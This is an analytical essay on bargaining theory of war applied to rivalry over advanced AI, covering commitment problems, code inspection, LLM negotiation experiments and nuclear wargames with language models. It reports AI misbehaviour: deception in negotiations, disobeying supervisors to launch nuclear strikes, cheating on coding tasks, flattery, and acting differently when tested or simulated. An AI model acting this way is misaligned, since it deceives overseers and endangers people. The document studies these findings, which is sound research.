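B would rather fight than disclose everything without conditions. In the last row, A's program commits A to giving B a share equal to B's true chance of winning. A weak B also gains, getting 0.25 instead of the 0.15 that A's tough demand would have left it. A's average payoff rises from 0.43 to 0.45, so A has reason to submit such a program before it knows which type of B it faces.

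Conditional disclosure solves the information problem only if the parties have already solved the commitment problem, because B must be able to rely on A's promise not to use what it learns. If A could break that promise and strike after the settlement, a strong B would end up with 0.60, less than it expects from war, so it would keep its secret.

B would not need A's promise if it could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. Such a proof may be difficult for an AI system whose secrets and intentions are stored in the same neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building systems from separate modules, or placing copies of both systems in a sealed box. The copies could read each other's full code but report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents. The parties would not need a mediator, but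 both would have to trust the box.

### When secrets unravel

If B's strength were its only secret, the ability to prove it might be enough for A to learn it. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and a settlement gives B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. If B never disclosed anything, A's estimate would be 0.5, so B would do better to prove its chance if it were 0.8. A's estimate for a silent B would then fall to 0.4, so B would also disclose a chance of 0.6. The estimate would then fall to 0.3, so B would disclose a chance of 0.4 too. B would gain nothing from proving a chance of 0.2, so A could infer that chance from B's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

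Unravelling can stop early if A is unsure whether B can prove anything. If half of such rivals lack the means, a silent B may be strong but unable to prove it, and A's estimate of B's chance of winning settles at about 0.43. If B's true chance is 0.4, it then gains by staying silent. Unravelling can also fail if proof takes a lot of resources or, as with the weak point, exposes something else.

It can fail even when B is free to disclose as much or as little as it likes. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors camp on the mountain above it, and the tougher they are, the higher they camp. An attacking enemy will drop paratroopers as close to the camp as it can, while the villagers want them to land far from their homes. If a village with a low camp disclosed the camp's location, it would draw the paratroopers towards its homes. If it says nothing, the enemy aims higher.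 With war costs of 0.1 for each side, a village stays silent, and fights, whenever its strength is below about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ability to prove things can also hurt the party that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that some parties that would rather keep some information from their rivals end up worse off than if they had no evidence to offer. An AI system that was easy to inspect might face the same problem, because a rival could treat any refusal to be inspected as an admission of weakness.

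### What can inspection prove?

A system that inspects another has to predict what the other will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 short programs written to play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Language models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

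Newer models would probably do better, but the task was also far easier than inspecting an AI system. People had written these programs line by line, whereas an AI system's behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters set by training. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different parties may use incompatible methods of commitment.

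A rival might also write code to mislead whoever reads it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write and revise programs over ten rounds, with each agent able to read the other's. Only agents instructed to deceive used feints with any frequency, and they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both.

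Even a perfect reading of a system's code doesn't show whether that code will control what the system does. A system could show its rival a peaceful copy of itself and act through another copy. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a program that could detect that it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this problem in their model by hiding from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. That might be hard to hide from a real AI system, because current models often detect that they are being tested.

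Limits on computation can also keep AI systems from settling disputes. Clifton points out that a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), such simulations can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but they can also leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible. Clifton adds that early systems might be able to start a war before they could build trustworthy successors.

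### Incompatible demands

Better inspection and commitment would not prevent miscoordination, and stronger commitments could make it worse. Suppose two systems must each commit to a bargaining position before seeing the other's. A firm system refuses anything less than 0.7 of the prize. A flexible one accepts 0.3 from a firm rival and splits the prize evenly with another flexible system. If both are firm, they fight, and each gets 0.2.

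Let p be the chance that the rival is flexible. Being firm is worth 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) and being flexible is worth 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p), so being firm is better if p is above one third. If each system thinks the other is 50% likely to be flexible, both choose to be firm and get 0.2, although both could have had 0.5. This happens even though neither was wrong about the other's strength and both kept their word. If they had been less able to bind themselves, one could have backed down.

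The danger remains even if each system can see the other's commitments. A flexible system that sees a firm commitment will accept 0.3, so each has reason to commit first, perhaps before it knows much about its rival. Clifton calls this the problem of commitment races.

One remedy is a fallback for incompatible demands. Clifton suggests commitments that move the dispute to a second round of bargaining if the first fails, and then to a third. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate this way, which can limit the losses if the parties hold suitable beliefs about each other. Those beliefs matter because a fallback also makes it safer to be firm. If two firm systems would each get 0.3 by renegotiating instead of 0.2 by fighting, a system facing a firm rival would no longer lose anything by being firm rather than yielding.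 The rival would then get only 0.3, when it might have got 0.7 if the system had yielded.

*Boomerang*, a proposal for a bargaining protocol, would instead impose a delay before any commitment became binding. When the delay ended, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. This would give two systems that both intended to stand firm a chance to notice that their commitments conflicted. It would help only if both had adopted the protocol, and they would still need a way to settle which of them should withdraw.

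Rivals can also clash over what counts as fair, even when they understand each other's rules. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament between nine written strategies. In each round, one player read the other's strategy and then either split a sum of money or kept all of it. A language model applied the written rules. Strategies that shared with cooperative players and took from exploiters did best. But two of the top three, each cooperative by its own standard, took everything when they met, because each counted as an offender under the other's rule. One punished players who shared with exploiters, since their generosity made exploitation profitable. The other punished anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player.

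Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. The rule against rewarding exploiters prevailed from about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes, and the rule protecting generous players prevailed from the rest. Some of the cooperation in the tournament came from the language model that applied the rules. When two strategies each share only if the other would share, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes. The model selected sharing, but two rival AI systems would have no third party to make that selection.

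### How current AI agents bargain

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents would use commitments enforced by a third party. Six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

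| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single round with no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a detailed record of past play | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a simpler record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can authorise to act for them | 70% |
| Contracts that make payments depend on what players do | 80% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the single round with no help can support full cooperation, but they also allow an equilibrium in which everyone defects. The results suggest that language models use binding agreements well. When the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the most successful models, it came close to full cooperation under contracts, mediators and repeated play. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, whereas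 hostile AI systems would have to create that enforcement themselves.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports experiments on bargaining with private information. A buyer and a seller, both run by the same language model, exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. Each had a price limit beyond which it would lose money, and the researchers varied who knew the other's limit. Across five models, the agents reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of trials.

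In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade, though their problem was much easier than the one facing rivals on the brink of war. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's lowest acceptable price was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. The agents knew enough to work out that $2.10 would suit both, whatever their exact limits were. Rivals who face a real information problem have no offer that is sure to suit both sides.

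The agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments were not honest about their price limits. An AI judge gave the better-informed agents an average of 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. But knowing more did not get them better prices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took about 70% of the gain from trade. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, and informed agents tended to give way, so not knowing the other side's limit worked like a commitment to a tough position.

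The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from its deals. When trained as a buyer or as a seller, it got better prices but became less honest. When trained to play both roles against itself, it reached fewer deals, which cut the total gain by up to 14% of what was available. The experiment used only one small model, but it gives some reason to worry about developers training AI agents to win the best terms for their owners. Two such agents could both bargain harder and fail to agree more often.

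## Do leaders and AI systems behave as the theory assumes?

The bargaining model describes when rational parties would fight, but real leaders and AI systems may not behave like those parties. *The Determinants of War in International Relations* (Lopez and Johnson, 2017) calls the model the most prominent current explanation for the outbreak of war. The main evidence on how states behave is the record of past wars, but the paper reports that only about one in 14,000 pairs of states goes to war in a given year. A cause that made war ten times as likely would raise that probability only to about one in 1,400, so researchers can easily miss it.

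### Do expected shifts in power lead to war?

According to the commitment explanation, a state attacks because it expects its rival to grow stronger, so a study that measures only current strength will miss the cause. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model of future power to estimate what leaders could have expected. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. But the estimates are only a proxy for leaders' beliefs, and some of the causation could run the other way, because a state that fears an attack has reason to arm.

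In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger tested a related prediction, that a war should be hard to end if neither side can trust a settlement. Using statistics and case studies, he found that wars arising from commitment problems tend to be unusually long and deadly. Historians' accounts also describe many leaders who reasoned "better now than later", according to the political scientist Jack Levy.

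*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds, in a theoretical model, that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. The simpler model used earlier does not make this distinction, so a 10% risk that B's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is as bad for B as a certain fall to 0.46. If the newer model is right, a small chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI could be more dangerous than a steady decline. The paper uses its data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 to test a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

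Laboratory games can test the theory more directly. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept it or fight. The rising player's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when this increase was smaller and when the rising player could make binding commitments. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. Unenforceable promises should not matter to purely selfish players who meet only once, so people seem to be somewhat more trusting or trustworthy than the simplest model assumes.

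None of this evidence covers a shift as fast as the one some people expect from AI, because economic shifts of that kind are extremely rare (Monteiro and Debs 2018, *An Economic Theory of War*).

### Was the invasion of Ukraine a preventive war?

Scholars disagree about whether a commitment problem explains Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Putin's Preventive War* presents the invasion as an attempt to act before Russia's position got worse. Ukraine had been rebuilding its army with Western help since 2014, and in 2019 it wrote the goal of joining NATO into its constitution. A promise of neutrality might not have reassured Russia, because a later Ukrainian government could have reversed it. Ukraine had even less reason to trust Russia, which had promised in 1994 to respect its borders and then seized Crimea.

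One objection is that the shift was not rapid. NATO had set no date for Ukraine to join, and several members were reluctant to admit it. Putin also published an essay in 2021 claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests he wanted control of Ukraine whatever happened to the balance of power.

Russian leaders also seem to have expected a quick victory. In the main power-shift example, B would not start a war if it expected the war to cost it more than 0.4 a year. A government that badly underestimates the cost can therefore start a preventive war it would otherwise have avoided. Fear of decline and misjudgement could both have contributed to Russia's decision, as in Fearon's reading of 1914, and the public record does not show how much each influenced Putin.

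### Can the theory predict a particular war?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that rationalist theory implies that nobody can reliably predict individual wars. If both sides can see something that affects their strength or resolve, they can allow for it in a settlement. They fight mostly because of things they cannot see, and researchers usually cannot see those things either. He compared this to poker: if each player were dealt the same hand every round, the others would soon learn it and nobody would have a reason to bet.

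Gartzke thought researchers could learn to predict which states would have crises, but would do little better than chance at predicting which crises would become wars. In the earlier example, where A gambled on B's costs, A's best demand still carried a 40% risk of war. An outsider with the same information could only give the same 40% estimate. The theory can therefore support a claim that secret AI programmes make war more likely, but it cannot be used to predict whether a particular confrontation over AI will end in war.

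Gartzke also doubted that commitment problems cause many wars. If a rising state cannot make a believable promise before the war, it is unclear why its rival would trust it enough to stop fighting. A war that must continue until one side can no longer fight will be so destructive that most states will avoid it. If a settlement can end the war sooner, well-informed states could have agreed to it at the start.

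The first part of this argument fits Weisiger's finding that such wars are especially severe. The second part is weaker because a war can remove the reason for distrust. A state that has destroyed its rival's weapons programme no longer needs a promise that the rival won't use it. The rival could have given up the programme peacefully, as in Chadefaux's model, but only if the other side could verify that it had done so and the programme had no other uses worth keeping.

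### Leaders who disagree, profit or care about honour

Jonathan Kirshner, in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), rejected the assumption that rational experts with the same facts should agree. Economists study the same statistics and still make different forecasts, and war is at least as hard to forecast as an economy. Fearon had treated such disagreement as a limit on rationality. Kirshner's objection matters for AI because experts disagree so much about what AGI could do that two governments could open all their data centres to each other and still both expect to win a war.

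Another objection concerns leaders who gain personally from war, which Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli analysed in *Political Bias and War* (2007). Suppose two countries have equal chances in a war, the loser must give the winner 20, and fighting costs each country 10. Each country then expects to lose 10. But if one leader keeps a large share of the spoils and bears little of the damage, and so counts gains three times as heavily as losses, the war is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 10 to that leader.

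If the other leader doesn't have this bias, a payment between about 3.3 and 10 can keep the peace. If both leaders have it, no payment can prevent war, because whoever paid would be giving up a war that looked profitable. Jackson and Morelli showed that without this bias, some payment can always prevent war in their model, provided both sides can rely on the agreement.

Overconfidence can lead to war even when leaders have nothing personal to gain. In a 2006 experiment, Dominic Johnson and colleagues had people play the leaders of rival countries. Players tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Other scholars emphasise honour and status. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648. He classed more than half of the motives as the pursuit of standing and fewer than a fifth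 as security.

Defenders of the bargaining model reply that it provides a baseline, because it shows how strong such motives must be to cause war. If each leader in the starting example also loses 0.05 in honour by compromising, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.55 and 0.65. A deal becomes impossible only if each loses more than 0.1. Similarly, overconfidence rules out a deal only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2.

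The model can include motives such as honour and private profit in the payoffs. This flexibility is a good reason to keep the model, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can make almost any war fit by adding enough of these motives afterwards. To test the theory, they have to measure the motives before a crisis and check whether those measurements predict the outcome.

### Nuclear crises between language models

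Researchers can simulate a crisis many times by having AI systems play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act for nations in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

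In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three more capable models, though newer models have since surpassed them. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

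In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

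GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, an accident had escalated an already extreme choice. Its behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. However, the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

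Some of this behaviour matches what the theory predicts. The models misrepresented their intentions, as parties with private information have reason to do. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne found that models in every game about a shift in power argued for acting before the balance changed. This is weak evidence that they would consider preventive war unprompted, because at least some of them were given a scenario which said that the opportunity might not come again.

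The models departed most from the theory on concessions. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model trying to win had little reason to value a compromise. For such a model the prize was indivisible, and near a deadline the losing side had nothing left to protect.

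### Why the escalation rates differ so much

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that changing a player's goal could produce nuclear war. They put two AI-run nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let them set their own aims. Red and Blue avoided war, and they avoided it again after Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red's instructions were to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

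League and Dawson suggest that AI players escalate because of the goals in the game rather than a general disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered, or rule out that models escalate because their training data contain so much writing about coercion and nuclear strategy.

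*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. Variations on the scenarios produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so if two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on any turn, at least one would use them in nearly half of the games, which is still far below 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the aims in Payne's games and the way each side reacted to the other's moves, which can't be tested with a single question.

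*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to isolate the effect of the rules. In each round, players chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs had the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Four models played 320 games in total.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who do not know how long the game will last | 65% |
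| The same, with three players | 81% |
| The same, with two players who know that it lasts ten rounds | 100% |
| The same as the first, but the players can send messages | 43% |

A known ending leads to war because nobody can retaliate after the last round. Players expect an attack in round ten, so they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and so on back to the start. Most of the wars in games with a known ending began in the first round. Results also differed greatly between models. GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of its games, while Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war in the two-player games of unknown length, whether or not players could send messages.

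Players could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, but almost all the wars began in the first, with or without messages. The reduction in wars in games with messages therefore came almost entirely from players who held back before they had read anything. Knowing that they would be able to talk, or having to write a message, seems to have mattered more than what the other side wrote.

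### What can these games show about AI advisers?

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI systems could still influence those decisions by assessing a crisis and proposing options. How much their answers vary may then matter as much as the average answer. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced very different advice.

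The models also advised different countries differently. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

A fixed list of answers can also hide a model's willingness to compromise. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time they did. The bargaining model depends on this kind of deal, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out.

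Tests can make AI models look more peaceful than they would be in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said the researcher was testing their alignment with human values lowered the average from about 21 to 7. The most important factor for 17 of the models had been the chance of success, but with the added sentence it was civilian casualties for 12 of them. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success, rather than because they all gave more weight to civilian casualties. A government that tested an AI adviser openly could therefore learn little about the advice it would get in a real crisis.

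Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. One concern is that when a model also acts as referee, it decides what happens in the simulated world and so can cause escalation itself. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions. They suit that purpose better than forecasting, because a single game in which an adviser recommends a needless nuclear strike can reveal a problem, even though a thousand peaceful games would not rule one out.

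The games are weaker evidence about AI negotiators because most of them offer no way to make an agreement binding. When software enforced agreements, the bargaining agents described earlier nearly always reached one.

### People in simulated AI crises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations, which it calls "Day After" games, to prepare officials and others for crises caused by advanced AI. Two Moonshots is the game closest to the commitment problem. According to RAND's Rich Girven, it opens with China announcing a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already.

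Predd and colleagues report that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their advice supports Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI affect stability. Bypassing those procedures could also weaken safeguards, such as consulting Congress, that might make American promises of restraint more believable.

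Other exercises in the series deal with dangers that are not mainly about bargaining between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The latest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption.

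Two Moonshots shows how informed people reason under pressure, but it is not a controlled test of the theory. Participants brought their own views of AGI, so those who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could separate the effect of that belief from the effect of existing policy preferences by telling some groups that the leader would keep its advantage and others that its rival would soon catch up.

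## Does a fast or a slow transition make each cause of war worse?

Participants in RAND's games gave different advice depending on how much time they thought they had. In the bargaining model, rivals need time to learn each other's strength and to adjust their deals as power shifts. A slow transition gives them more time to do both, but also more years in which a war could start.

The speed of progress is different from the size of a lead and from secrecy, though the three are easy to confuse. If two rivals both start improving ten times as fast and stay level, their chances of winning don't change, so neither has a new reason to attack. A slow project can still lead to war if one side is far ahead or hides its work.

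### How fast is AI improving now?

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 interviewing staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

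Much of the evidence for this estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The published figures rely heavily on an index of model capabilities, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For all developers' models together, the figure is 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI), points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

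Even Anthropic had trouble noticing when AI progress accelerated. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold is met when a year of progress equals two at the earlier pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones.

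METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. These researchers had access to Anthropic's data, so a foreign government would probably be much less certain.

The pace could rise further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as their own work, AI must speed up that work by the square of this figure, or about four to nine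 times. New ideas also become harder to find as progress continues, so Cotra puts the current speed-up at perhaps ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If better models keep increasing this speed-up, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that nothing else will start to hold research back, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, calls it naive.

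Military power may change more slowly than AI research advances. Rendall and colleagues note the objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The objection is stronger for submarines and missiles than for cyber weapons, which are mostly software. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

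### Kreps on the danger of a long wait

In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would fight over. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge one another.

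Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma. A state may arm only to defend itself, but a rival that cannot tell this assumes the worst and arms too. Each may then believe it would do better to fight now than to face a stronger enemy later. Kreps blames such uncertainty for the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the problem to be worse with AI, because the important advances lie in data, code and private computing clusters. Companies also follow their own timetables, so one could provoke a crisis that no government had planned.

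Kreps thinks AGI could reduce this uncertainty once it arrived. A government might use it to estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on a rival's domestic politics, or the risk that a proxy conflict would spread. She does not expect countries to accept a single system run by the United Nations. She imagines that governments and companies would build their own simulations but agree on common assumptions and formats. This would make their forecasts more alike, which she considers an advantage when rivals are trying to predict the results of a military move.

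The bargaining model partly supports this, because rivals who share an estimate of the odds can settle even if the estimate is wrong. But a simulation can't supply facts that a government has hidden, and a state that wants better terms has reason to overstate its own forces in the inputs. Shared forecasts would therefore help much more with honest misunderstandings than with private information that a party wants to misrepresent.

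Kreps recognises that a state could gain by hiding its work while its rival was open, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She proposes gradual steps, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. AI systems could also produce false forecasts that pushed a crisis towards war. She wants armed forces to start testing for such errors early and agree on how to respond to them, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. On this view, delay would also leave them with less practice at this.

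### Brundage on the danger of speed

In the same collection, Brundage argues that the race itself is dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Companies and governments racing to that point have reason to neglect safety, and governments will have little time to understand what is happening.

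Brundage sees signs of this in the companies' behaviour. As of 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. External testers often had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods might explain part of the change, but in that case, he argues, companies should have been fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much, and coding systems from several companies sometimes cheated on their tasks.

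Brundage lists several crises that speed could make more likely. Two of them, an attack with AI-designed biological or cyber weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system, could begin without a dispute between states. The others are wars, including a "flash war" in which automated weapons respond to one another so quickly that people cannot intervene. He compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when the stock market suddenly fell. Leaders in earlier crises had at least some time to talk and think. A hotline, such as the one the United States and China agreed on in 2026, might be too slow to stop machines that were already fighting.

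Brundage also fears that a state would attack a rival before the rival could complete a system that might disable the state's nuclear weapons. He calls this a pre-emptive war, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutually assured destruction, build contacts between their armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

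Speed matters more to some of these dangers than to others. Neglect of safety comes mainly from competition. Judging by the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it can be worst when rivals are nearly level and a small lead is decisive, whatever the year-to-year pace. A large lead reduces the temptation to neglect safety but gives the weaker side more reason to attack. The risk of flash wars depends on how far armed forces have automated their weapons, and it will last longer if they automate early in a slow transition. Speed more directly affects whether rivals have enough time to build stable relations.

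Brundage thinks disaster is avoidable. He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for human control and for security against theft, with verification and incentives to take part. He argues that the cost would be trivial compared with what companies are spending on AI. But a good agreement takes time to write and test. He notes that governments created nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for them.

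### Does the case for speed survive a shorter timetable?

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Doubling the pace would spare the world 15 years of ambiguity if AGI is 30 years away, but only one year if it is two years away. The benefit is therefore much smaller on Brundage's timetable, and METR's evidence fits that timetable better than it fits Kreps's. The shorter timetable would also leave less time to set up the shared simulations and reporting that her proposal needs.

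She also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that rivals can follow one another's progress through published test results, estimates of computing power and some disclosure about models. Without that transparency, faster progress leaves each side knowing less about the other's current capabilities. If a government learns about its rival's advances six months late and the pace of progress doubles, the advances it doesn't yet know about would have taken a year at the old pace.

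The earlier model of uncertainty about strength shows why this could matter. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and war costs each side 0.1. A will gamble on a tough demand only if a strong B's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher than a weak B's. Now suppose six months of hidden progress at the old pace could change B's chance of winning by 0.15.

| Pace of progress | Delay before A learns of it | Possible hidden change in B's chance | A's best demand | Risk of war |
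|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Six months | 0.15 | Safe | 0% |
| Double | Six months | 0.30 | Tough | 50% |
| Double | Three months | 0.15 | Safe | 0% |

Halving the delay cancels the effect of doubling the pace. In this example, slow, visible progress is safest, and fast, visible progress can be as safe as slow, partly hidden progress. Kreps is right that visibility helps, but the example gives no reason to speed up unless doing so also makes progress easier to see.

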